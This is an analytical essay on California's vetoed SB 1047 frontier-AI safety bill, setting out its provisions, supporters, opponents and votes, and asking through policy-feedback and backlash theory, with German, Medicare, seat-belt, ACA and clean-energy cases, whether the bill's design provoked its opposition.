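# Self-undermining policy feedback and the campaign against California's SB 1047

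## What was SB 1047, and how did it reach a veto?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have regulated only a handful of companies, but by then its opponents also included open-source programmers, startup investors, university researchers and members of the US Congress, most of whom would never have trained a model large enough for it to cover. Several of the disputes were about its definitions, so readers need to know what the bill contained to judge whether its provisions led these people to oppose it.

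### Models, compute and weights

The models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. A frontier model is at or near the limit of current capability and is usually among the most expensive to train.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The smallest system that met the bill's definition of a computing cluster was a set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would take about 11.6 days to reach the threshold. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so it would take longer in practice.

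A developer that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data, generally at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to work with medical notes, and someone else might use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals.

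### What the final bill required

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) that went to the governor applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. Because both conditions had to hold, a model could pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill if computing became cheaper. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. News reports often gave only the dollar figures, as CalMatters (2024) did. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to reset the operation counts every year. It could not change the dollar amounts, which the bill adjusted only for inflation.

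The duties also applied to derivatives of covered models. These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified by means other than fine-tuning. Fine-tuned copies also counted if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, the bill treated a copy that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million as neither a covered model nor a derivative. The original developer still had to consider such copies because its testing plan had to describe how it assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

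Everything in the bill hung on the idea of a "critical harm", which meant any of four things that a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for
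- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The $500 million figure thus applied to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime clauses but not to the weapons clause. The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties". It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to them. It also did not cover biased hiring tools or fake pornography, which worried many other advocates of AI regulation.

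Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol, which was the centre of the scheme, had to set out the developer's safeguards, its tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state Attorney General the full one on request. Before releasing the model, it had to run those tests and keep records of them, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

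The bill required developers to take reasonable care, the negligence-law standard of what a sensible person in the same position would do. Earlier versions had said "reasonable assurance." The bill listed evidence for a court to weigh, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models. So a developer that fell behind its competitors on safety would have had a harder time defending itself.

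Opponents called the shutdown requirement a kill switch. In the final text, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy or derivative the developer controlled, but not copies that other people ran on their own computers.

The bill also required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included stolen or leaked weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to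 cut that customer off.

The bill's whistleblower provisions went further than the rest. Employees, contractors and even unpaid advisers working on these risks could report concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not stop them or retaliate. This protection applied even when the dangerous model was too small for the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law.

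The bill gave enforcement mainly to the Attorney General, who could bring civil suits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. A paperwork failure that endangered nobody would not have brought these penalties, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order compliance. Courts could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages.

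The Government Operations Agency would have written the auditing rules and the guidance, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have had one seat for the open-source community and one for the AI industry. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in June, gave oversight to a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division.

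SB 1047 also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would widen access to computing power for people without large budgets. The final text would only have set up a 14-member consortium to draw up a framework for the cluster by January 2026, and only if a later state budget paid for it. Accounts of the bill often describe it as if it would have built the cluster itself. Startups and academics, two groups the legislature's findings named as needing access to computing, could count on very little from it.

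### Sponsors, supporters and opponents

SB 1047 had three sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that help to develop a bill and campaign for it. They were the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk; Economic Security California, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode, a youth-led group that works on AI.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company. Former OpenAI employees who had criticised its safety practices, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, also supported the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in its favour, and more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement of support.

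The opposition was at least as mixed. Open-source developers, who publish code and models for others to reuse, feared that the legal risk would discourage companies from releasing weights at all. Startup founders and their investors expected the costs to reach young companies despite the bill's thresholds. Most of the large AI companies, including OpenAI, also opposed the bill, as Tong (2024) reported for Reuters in *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature*. Established trade associations lobbied against it on behalf of the wider technology industry. Among academics, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Ion Stoica of Berkeley objected, and researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against it. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also opposed it, although both of them supported it. So did nine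 California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, even though a fellow Democrat had written the bill.

### From the intent bill to the veto

Wiener began in September 2023 with SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what a legislator plans to do but has no working provisions. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. A California bill must pass committees and a floor vote in the house where it starts, then do the same in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes. The bill history on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page lists every vote on SB 1047 and ten amended versions, five in each house.

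| Date in 2024 | Vote | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
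| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, accepting the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Press reports of the August votes disagree. For the Assembly, the official record is the California Legislature's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists 48 members in favour and 16 against. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave 41–9, Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gave 41–7, and CalMatters gave 48–15. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so the two 41-vote counts were probably taken before voting had finished. CalMatters may have confused the number of votes against with the 15 members who did not vote.

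The Senate discrepancy is smaller and easier to trace. In CalMatters' session transcript, *Senate Floor*, the presiding officer announces 29 ayes and 9 noes, and Bloomberg Law reported that figure. The bill history has 30–9, presumably because one more senator added an aye after the announcement. The correct final counts are therefore 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate.

The table shows only one no vote in the four votes up to and including the Senate's on 21 May, although the bill's text had been public for more than three months. The other no votes came in July and August, as did much of the public argument. Most of the academics' letters and the statements from Congress date from August. Widely visible opposition thus followed the first Senate vote and kept growing while Wiener was narrowing the bill.

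However, votes are only a rough measure of a campaign's effect. In the 40-seat Senate, the ayes fell only from 32 to 30 between May and August, so most of the increase in noes came from senators who had not voted the first time. Several unrelated bills also drew nine noes on the morning of the August vote, including one on bicycle and pedestrian routes and another on help for workers excluded from unemployment insurance. Nobody spoke against SB 1047 before the vote. Some of the rise may therefore be ordinary party opposition, unrelated to what investors or programmers had said. The Assembly's 16 noes are harder to explain that way, since they included Democrats such as Jacqui Irwin and Evan Low.

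The campaign then turned to the governor. Pelosi was still attacking the bill as it left the legislature, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024). The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September, and he had until 30 September to act on it. He vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. The legislature had until 30 November to override the veto, which required two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed with 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly, and the legislature did not override the veto.

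## What is self-undermining feedback, and can an unenacted bill cause it?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before any company had to comply with it, so its opponents were reacting to the bill's text or to predictions of its effects. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of how policies generate opposition to themselves, but they built it mostly from laws already in force. Applying it to a bill that never took effect requires some argument.

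### How policies shape later politics

In 1935 the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". He meant that laws change the competition between parties and interest groups as well as resulting from it. Scholars began to call this policy feedback in the late 1980s, and Paul Pierson set the idea out systematically in 1993. Pierson argued that a policy gives people resources, such as money or free time, and that people also draw conclusions from it about where they stand with the government. Both can affect whether they take part in politics, and on which side. People also arrange their lives and businesses around a policy, which makes it harder to undo.

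For a long time, researchers concentrated on self-reinforcing feedback, in which a policy builds its own support. The usual example is Social Security, the American public pension, which gave older people income and leisure that made them more able to vote and lobby in its defence. In self-undermining feedback, a policy strengthens its opponents or weakens its supporters, which makes its reversal or retrenchment more likely. Some scholars call this negative feedback, but others use that term for a system that corrects itself and returns to where it started, so "self-undermining" is less ambiguous. One law can have both effects at once on different people. Even researchers who stress self-undermining feedback generally think that self-reinforcement usually prevails.

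In the simplest model of policy feedback, a policy at one time (t1) sets off a mechanism that changes the same policy at a later time (t2). The cause at t1 might be the wording of the law, what officials actually deliver under it, or the results. Researchers cannot observe the feedback directly, so they infer it by comparing the policy at t1 and t2 and tracing what happened in between.

It is hard to tell whether a policy caused a later outcome when outside forces could also explain it. Suppose a country with a powerful trucking lobby reserves its fuel tax for roads, and years later spends more on roads than its neighbour does. Reserving the tax may have protected the money, or the lobby may have been strong enough throughout to secure both the tax and the spending, in which case the tax made no difference. Similarly, California's technology industry had money and political connections long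 before Wiener drafted SB 1047, and its strength might explain the veto whatever the bill contained.

### Jacobs and Weaver's mechanisms

In 2015, Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways a policy could undo itself, which they expected to find in democracies: unanticipated losses for organised interests, politicians who exploit voters' dislike of losses, and a growing set of alternatives to the policy.

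Unanticipated losses arise when an interest group accepts a law, or fails to stop it, without foreseeing how the law will harm it. The benefits may come before the losses, or a compromise made to pass the law may have consequences that nobody worked out. The group turns against the law when the losses arrive. Leah Stokes, who studied American states that retreated from their clean-energy laws, calls the early confusion the "fog of enactment". Fossil-fuel companies and electric utilities underestimated some of those laws, then attacked them once the effects became clear.

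The mechanism involving voters depends on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A politician who wants to damage a law can point to the people who lose from it, even if more people gain. Most voters know little about policy details, so politicians and the media have much freedom in how they present the losses. But public attention tends to move on, and backers may give up on a campaign that keeps failing.

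A wider range of alternatives matters because opposition to a policy is rarely enough to replace it. Developing a replacement takes time and money, and groups that lose from the existing policy have a reason to provide them. These groups find more options when several rival institutions have expertise than when one close-knit circle holds it all. In 2017 Republicans narrowly failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, in large part because they could not agree on an alternative that would let 20 million or more people keep their coverage.

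Losses do the most political damage when they are concentrated on a few identifiable groups. If a rule's $40 million cost is spread across all Californians, each loses about a dollar, which is too little to prompt anyone to fight the rule. If ten companies split the same cost, each loses $4 million and has good reason to hire a lobbyist. Groups in that position may form a new coalition, strengthen an old one, or abandon the coalition that supported the policy. They react to the losses they perceive, which may be larger or smaller than the real ones.

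Groups fight a policy harder when its costs appear soon after enactment, because they have not yet spent money on adapting. A fight is also more likely if they were organised and united behind the old arrangement, if a friendlier party takes power, or if they can afford to challenge the policy somewhere else, such as in court. In all of these cases the groups are trying to undo an existing law, which is harder than opposing a bill, since a bill's opponents only have to keep things as they are.

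### Patashnik's conditions for backlash

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, studies a related idea called policy backlash. His *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) defines it as mobilisation against a policy "during or after its enactment" that weakens the policy's supporters and makes it less likely to become established and grow. He treated it as an extreme case of negative feedback. People might mobilise because they expect material losses, or because they feel that a policy shows too little respect for their values or social standing. Patashnik thought that policies for consumers and other scattered groups were especially vulnerable, because the beneficiaries often have little reason or capacity to defend them while the opponents have plenty of both. A law to prevent AI catastrophes has beneficiaries of this kind, since almost everyone would gain a little safety but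 hardly anyone would notice.

*Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) develops a theory of when a threat to somebody's interests produces a backlash and when it does not. In "How backlash came to define American politics" (2024), an episode of Brown's podcast *Trending Globally*, Patashnik named motives, means and political opportunities as the three ingredients of a backlash.

A motive usually comes from the policy's design, which may impose costs on a region or an organised constituency, give benefits to people whom others consider undeserving, or threaten values and institutions that people are strongly attached to. Means are whatever a group needs to act on its grievance, including money and knowledge of how the political process works. Patashnik said in the interview that opportunity depends largely on whether other people, such as politicians who expect to gain from it, will amplify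 the grievance. In a review of *Countermobilization*, SoRelle (2025) put more weight on institutions, because American government offers many places to contest a decision and a group can look among them for a sympathetic policymaker.

Opponents of SB 1047 had both kinds of opportunity. The bill went through six committees and three floor votes before reaching the governor. Nine members of Congress had no vote on it, but they could endorse other people's objections.

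The evidence for the theory comes from case studies and a database of more than two thousand New York Times articles about backlash since the 1960s. Journalists chose which disputes to call a backlash, so the database is a better measure of reported backlash than of actual backlash. The case studies are more persuasive because, as SoRelle noted, they include policy changes that did not set off a countermobilisation, such as the rescue of the savings and loan industry and the decision to let people convicted of drug felonies receive welfare. Patashnik needed these cases to show that the conditions distinguish policies that provoke a backlash from policies that do not.

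SoRelle pointed out that Patashnik's conditions resemble those that the sociologist Sidney Tarrow proposed in 1994 for protest movements. In SoRelle's reading, Patashnik adds a link between a policy's design and the grievance that starts a movement. That link is the part of the theory that matters most for SB 1047. California's technology industry would have had much the same means and opportunities to oppose any AI bill in 2024, but Wiener controlled the bill's text and so had some control over the industry's motives.

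### A bill that never took effect

On the strict definition, SB 1047 caused no feedback, because no policy existed at t1. No developer wrote a safety protocol under the bill, paid an auditor or faced a penalty, so nobody could learn from experience that it was harmful.

Jacobs and Weaver's account of unanticipated losses cannot apply to SB 1047, because such losses come to light only once a law is operating, and the bill never took effect. Its opponents acted on losses they anticipated, rightly or wrongly. The other two mechanisms are easier to extend to an unenacted bill. A politician can warn voters about a proposal as easily as about a law, perhaps more easily, since nobody can yet check the warning against results. A failed bill can also lead people to look for alternatives, and the narrower state laws and the push for federal preemption came after SB 1047.

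Patashnik's concept of backlash fits SB 1047 better. The phrase "during or after its enactment" is ambiguous about a bill that a governor vetoes, but Patashnik has since counted resistance to an attempted change as backlash too. In the Trending Globally interview, his examples included the reaction to the Democrats' cap-and-trade bill for carbon emissions, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never became law. SB 1047 easily meets this standard, so what happened to it in 2024 is accurately called "backlash" rather than "self-undermining feedback", which applies to laws that took effect.

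SB 1047 can also fit the strict definition if the policy at t1 is the absence of regulation. Developers had been free to publish the weights of their models, and by 2024 startups and university laboratories had built products and research on them, so they had something to lose. On that reading, opposition to the bill was self-reinforcing feedback from the absence of regulation, much like pensioners' opposition to proposed pension cuts. This is a fair description of at least some of the opponents, but it doesn't explain which provisions made them feel that the bill put their work at risk.

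Choosing a definition only determines what to call the opposition. Whether a proposal can change people's politics the way an operating law does is an empirical question, and the best evidence on it comes from home heating in Germany.

### The German heating law

In 2023, when three-quarters of German homes used fossil fuels for heating, the German government proposed that newly installed heating systems should run on at least 65 percent renewable energy. *Not in My Basement* (Bechtel, Blossey and Michel 2026) recounts what followed. The press published a leaked draft in late February, before the cabinet had approved it, and many people understood it as a blanket ban on new gas and oil boilers from the following January. The bill went through months of argument and revision, and an intervention by the Constitutional Court delayed it. On 8 September, parliament passed a softer version with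 longer transition periods and a 30 percent subsidy. The new rules began to apply in 2024, so the public spent most of a year reacting to a measure that had not yet imposed any costs.

Kramer's *Not in My Basement!*, a separate study despite its title, uses a panel survey of 8,335 people in four waves, directly before, during and after the dispute. Its difference-in-differences design compares how much attitudes changed among people heavily exposed to the costs with how much they changed among everyone else over the same months. If general irritation with the government lowered everyone's answers equally, the comparison removes that effect. This leaves the extra change among the exposed group, provided that the two groups' attitudes would otherwise have moved in parallel.

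Exposure to the costs significantly reduced people's willingness to pay for further climate policy and their trust in government. The declines were sharpest among people on low and middle incomes, and lasted for the whole survey period even though the government had weakened its plan. So a proposal can have political effects before it becomes law, and weakening it does not necessarily reverse them. Kramer also concluded that surveys taken in advance underestimate opposition to climate policy, because people adjust their views once the costs become tangible.

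The voting results are consistent with this. Kistinger and Kögel linked the law's costs to changes in the vote in the October 2023 state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, held after the law passed but before its requirements applied. In their main estimate, conservative opposition parties gained 6.5 percentage points and the far right gained 2.4, while the parties in the federal government lost 2.9.

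The German case has limited implications for SB 1047. The German government weakened its proposal but did not withdraw it, and the final law still imposed costs on many of the same homeowners, so some of the lasting resentment may have been a response to those costs rather than to the first draft. Kramer also studied households, not trade associations. Unlike a voter who has lost trust in the government and has no particular occasion to regain it, a trade association can drop its opposition as soon as it gets the amendment it wanted.

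Bechtel and colleagues found that many Germans outside the group with the most to pay still felt affected by the law. This is harder to explain with a theory that starts from a policy's costs. They surveyed 2,377 people in the winter of 2024–25 and asked, through open questions and interviews with a chatbot, how the law had affected their household finances. A third were homeowners with fossil-fuel heating, who had the most to pay. But 46 percent of all respondents described some economic effect on their household, as did 40 percent of those outside this group. Among supporters of the far-right Alternative for Germany, 37 percent owned a home with fossil-fuel heating, but 60 percent felt affected. The most common explanation was the rising cost of heating, which was probably due more to the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine than to a law about new boilers.

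Among the themes the researchers coded, the belief that the government had overreached was the strongest predictor of opposition. They could not establish that this belief caused the opposition, and people who already disliked the Greens may have used it to justify their opposition. In an experiment with hypothetical versions of the law, lower costs and larger subsidies increased support, but even the most favourable version did not win a majority.

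Kramer's result and this one are compatible. Real exposure to costs pushed some people towards opposition, and party loyalty and half-understood news reports drew in many others with little to lose. Like the German renters, some of SB 1047's opponents may have been mistaken about what the bill would do to them, so its opponents need not match the list of companies it regulated.

Timing may have made opposition to SB 1047 worse. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (2025) suggests that opposition peaks before a policy begins. According to the abstract *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, the research used existing survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with another 4,629, covering measures such as carbon taxes, car bans and vaccination mandates. People reacted more negatively to a policy before implementation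 than after it, apparently because they were thinking about what they would personally lose rather than what society would gain. If AI developers behave like the people in these samples, the veto came when hostility was near its peak, and nobody can know whether it would have subsided.

### Backlash or ordinary lobbying?

SoRelle admired Patashnik's book but doubted that such a broad definition of backlash is useful, because it may include "run-of-the-mill politics". She saw little gain in applying the word to patients who organised out of frustration with the costs of managed-care insurance, or to interest groups that mobilise to avoid losing resources under a proposed policy. The campaign against SB 1047 is close to the second example.

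The older theory behind this objection comes mainly from James Q. Wilson, who in the 1970s classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread over many.

| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight each other | Entrepreneurial politics: organised losers face a scattered public |
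| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: a few beneficiaries lobby and few people object | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise |

SB 1047 looks like a clear case of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. A handful of companies would have borne most of the direct costs, while everyone would have benefited from a lower risk of catastrophe. Wilson thought such a policy needs an entrepreneur who can rally the public behind an interest it is barely aware of. Wiener and the bill's three sponsors took that role. The theory also predicts that the regulated companies will resist, and most of the large ones did, so all of this can be explained without policy feedback.

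SoRelle would reserve the word "backlash" for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. Her clearest example from the book is the conservative campaign in North Carolina against legal protections for transgender people. The campaigners faced no concentrated costs, but they felt their standing had fallen. By that definition, a programmer who resented the suggestion that publishing a model is dangerous might have been part of a backlash against SB 1047, but a company that lobbied against the bill to avoid audit fees was not.

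The best reply to SoRelle is to concede most of this, since the objection is to the label "self-undermining feedback" and leaves intact the claim that a bill's provisions affect who opposes it. For someone drafting an AI law, the practical question is whether different provisions would have produced different opponents. Wilson's theory gives a reason to expect that they would. If concentrated costs create opponents, then changing who bears those costs should change who opposes the bill.

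Wilson takes the groups and their interests as given and predicts which of them will join a political fight, but feedback theorists hold that a policy can also change the groups themselves. People who had nothing to do with one another can form an alliance, learn how a legislature works, raise money, and remain available for the next fight. Ordinary interest-group politics would describe the SB 1047 episode well enough if the bill's opponents had disbanded after the veto. But if they built organisations that influenced later laws, something closer to feedback took place, even though the bill was never enacted.

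Pierson objected to typologies like Wilson's because a single policy has several politically important features, each with its own consequences, and because the parties and institutions around it also affect the result. In SB 1047, the audit rules concentrated costs on a few developers, the treatment of derivative models worried a far larger and more scattered group, and CalCompute was meant to benefit startups and academics. Because the bill does not fit into one cell of the table, the analysis has to go provision by provision.

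### What would show that design caused the opposition

The rival explanation is that the technology industry and its allies would have fought any AI safety law with penalties. Three tests can help separate this from the claim that the bill's design provoked their opposition.

If the bill's design shaped the opposition, each group should object mainly to the provisions that hurt it. Open-source developers should complain mainly about duties that cover copies outside a developer's control, and startups about costs and liability that might reach small companies. Groups that a provision does not affect should say less about it. If every group instead raised the same objections, a coordinated campaign or a general dislike of regulation would be the more likely cause. Given the German findings, this test must compare objections with what people believed a provision would do, and then check separately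 whether the text supported that belief. Even a good match would be fairly weak evidence, because a company that opposes all regulation will still quote whichever clause sounds worst.

Opposition should also fall once the offending provisions are removed. The bill's ten amended versions make it possible to check this. If an organisation named a particular clause in the spring and dropped its opposition after Wiener deleted it, that would be strong evidence for the design explanation. Bills attract more attention as they get closer to passing, so total opposition can grow even while the amendments are working. A fairer comparison, which uses the same logic as Kramer's, is between the groups whose complaints Wiener met and the groups whose complaints he did not. A drop in opposition among the first set would support the design explanation. The absence of a drop would count against it, but not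 decisively, since Kramer found that resentment can outlast the proposal that provoked it, and some opponents may never have read the amended text.

Finally, similar bills without those provisions should meet less resistance. This test comes closest to what a legislator wants to know, but it is also the easiest to misread, because circumstances change between bills and people remember the last fight. Companies might accept a mild state law because they have come to think some law is inevitable, or because they expect Congress to override it. The comparison is most informative when the same organisations took a position on both bills and gave their reasons, and when the later bill kept some of the disputed provisions and dropped others. An organisation that supports the new bill but still attacks the clauses kept from the old one shows which parts of the design it objected to.

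## Which features made earlier reforms create their own opponents?

Wilson's theory predicts that a law will struggle if it puts its costs on organised groups and spreads its benefits thinly. Yet some such laws have lasted for decades, and Congress has scrapped laws that cost each person very little. Comparing American reforms that met heavy resistance with a few that did not gives a better idea of which design features provoke opposition.

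### The Medicare surtax

President Ronald Reagan signed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in July 1988. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, and the Act was its largest expansion since 1965. It limited what patients paid for hospital care and doctors' bills, and added coverage for prescription drugs. Reagan and Congress required Medicare's beneficiaries to cover the whole cost of the expansion. From 1989 they paid about $4 more a month. Those who owed income tax also paid a surtax of 15 percent of their tax bill, up to a maximum of $800 each in the first year, which was due to rise to $1,050 by 1993.

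The losers were the roughly two in five retirees who were well-off enough to owe any surtax. Many would be paying for coverage similar to what they already had through a former employer. They also had to pay before most of the benefits arrived. The surtax began with 1989 income, but the cap on doctors' bills did not start until 1990, and the main drug benefit was not due until 1991.

AARP, the largest organisation of older Americans, supported the Act. A rival group, the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, ran a mail campaign against the surtax, and retirees formed their own local groups. In August 1989 protesters in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House committee responsible for taxes. Many who complained owed little or nothing but believed they would have to pay the full $800. Poorer retirees, who stood to gain the most, did not mobilise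 to save the Act.

The House had passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by 328–72, but in October 1989 it voted 360–66 for repeal, and by the end of the year nearly all of the Act was gone. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said the Act "collapsed of its own weight".

### The seat-belt interlock

Very little money was at stake in the fight over the seat-belt interlock. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required 1974 model-year cars to have this device, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The device was inexpensive and effective. The Marist Poll cites a study that found higher belt use in cars with the interlock than in cars with reminder systems or no system.

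No company or region bore a concentrated loss, and carmakers preferred the interlock to air bags, which the government was also considering. But drivers encountered the interlock every time they started the car, and a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could set it off. "An enormous political backlash ensued," the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw said in a history of seat-belt laws that Roos wrote for History.com. Drivers complained to Congress themselves, without needing a trade association to speak for them. In October 1974, Congress barred the agency from requiring interlocks and limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. It also gave itself a veto over future air-bag rules, so the backlash against the interlock reduced the agency's power over other safety devices too.

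This case is hard to explain with a theory based on concentrated losses, because each driver lost only a few seconds and suffered a minor indignity. But everyone could see who was responsible. The regulated industry went along with the rule, but that didn't protect it either.

A similar argument began in the 1980s, when states started requiring people to wear seat belts. One Michigan legislator called a belt bill a lesson in "mass hysteria" and warned that the government would outlaw smoking next. These laws survived, and nearly every state now has one. Like the interlock, they required drivers to buckle up, but a driver could ignore them, and many at first allowed police to issue a ticket only after stopping the car for another offence. People may tolerate a duty more easily than a machine that enforces it, although attitudes to seat belts had also changed by then.

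### The Affordable Care Act

Accounts differ on whether the Affordable Care Act's costs or its benefits came first. According to one, Congress put popular provisions early and unpopular ones late. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center almost the opposite, that the law had visible costs up front while its main benefits were three or four years away.

The Affordable Care Act introduced a few cheap, popular benefits in 2010, including the right of young adults to stay on a parent's insurance until they were 26. The expensive benefits began in 2014, when the government started to subsidise private insurance and expand Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. In late 2013, insurers cancelled many policies that fell short of the new standards, and in 2014 the individual mandate, a tax penalty for going without insurance, took effect. For more than three years, most people had experienced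 neither the main costs nor the main benefits, so opponents could describe the costs as they liked.

The Affordable Care Act had many losers. As Patashnik explained on Trending Globally, they included people whose insurers cancelled their plans; medical device makers, who faced a new tax; and doctors and hospitals, whose Medicare payments fell. Others objected to the mandate because they thought the government should not make them buy insurance. Most of these people had no organisation in common, but the Republican Party provided one. It fought the law in Congress, state legislatures and the courts, and gained more than 60 House seats in the 2010 elections.

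The Affordable Care Act survived, but Congress repealed or weakened several parts of it. Congress reduced the individual mandate's penalty to zero and abolished a board meant to restrain Medicare spending before anyone had been appointed to it. The "Cadillac tax" on expensive employer health plans was due to start in 2018, but Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019, before it took effect. Economists had counted on the tax and the board to control costs. Delay had made both easier to pass, but it also gave employers, unions and the health industry years to get rid of them, and no group of beneficiaries had reason to defend them.

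Galvin and Thurston (2017) argued in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that policies often fail to create their own supporters. Opinion of the Affordable Care Act improved among people who enrolled through the new insurance marketplaces but worsened among those who gained nothing. These included people in states that had refused to expand Medicaid, who may have blamed the Democrats who passed the law for their state government's decision. Republicans who gained coverage became more likely to support the law, but did not necessarily come to like the Democrats more.

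Medicaid had better-organised supporters. In Patashnik's account, it helped to save the whole law because hospitals, insurers and many governors had come to depend on its funding. They knew how to lobby, though the programme was meant to serve patients.

### Clean-energy laws and the fog of enactment

In all three disputes, people opposed a law early, sometimes because they overestimated what it would cost them. Stokes found a different pattern in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio, which adopted renewable portfolio standards. These laws require electricity suppliers to get a rising share of their power from renewable sources by a set date. Several companies that later attacked such laws had let them pass.

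Stokes attributes this to the "fog of enactment", adapted from Clausewitz's "fog of war". When a legislature votes on a bill, neither lawmakers nor lobbyists can be sure what it will do. The Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, a review of Stokes's book, explains that this uncertainty is greatest for policies that are new, technical, or divided between levels of government. Legislators and their staff admitted to Stokes that they often could not predict a law's consequences, even in their own specialism. Stokes said in the Niskanen Center's *When and where can climate policy succeed* that Congress often focuses on provisions that turn out not to matter and spends little time on the ones that do.

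Utilities made the same mistake. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Energy Policy*, some were preoccupied with the reorganisation of their industry or could not see how a small amount of wind and solar power might give renewables a foothold. Texas adopted its standard in 1999 as part of a much larger law restructuring its electricity market, so the companies had other changes to consider.

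Once a law takes effect, companies in that state and elsewhere can see what it costs the companies it covers. Utilities and conservative groups studied what had happened in the states that first adopted renewable energy standards, then organised across state lines. Ohio's legislature passed its standard in 2008 with almost no dissent. It froze the standard in 2014, and in 2019 cut the target to 8.5 percent as part of a law that also subsidised nuclear plants. The utility FirstEnergy later admitted paying about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state House to get that law passed. Kansas made its standard voluntary in 2015. By the early 2020s, ten states had weakened or repealed their standards.

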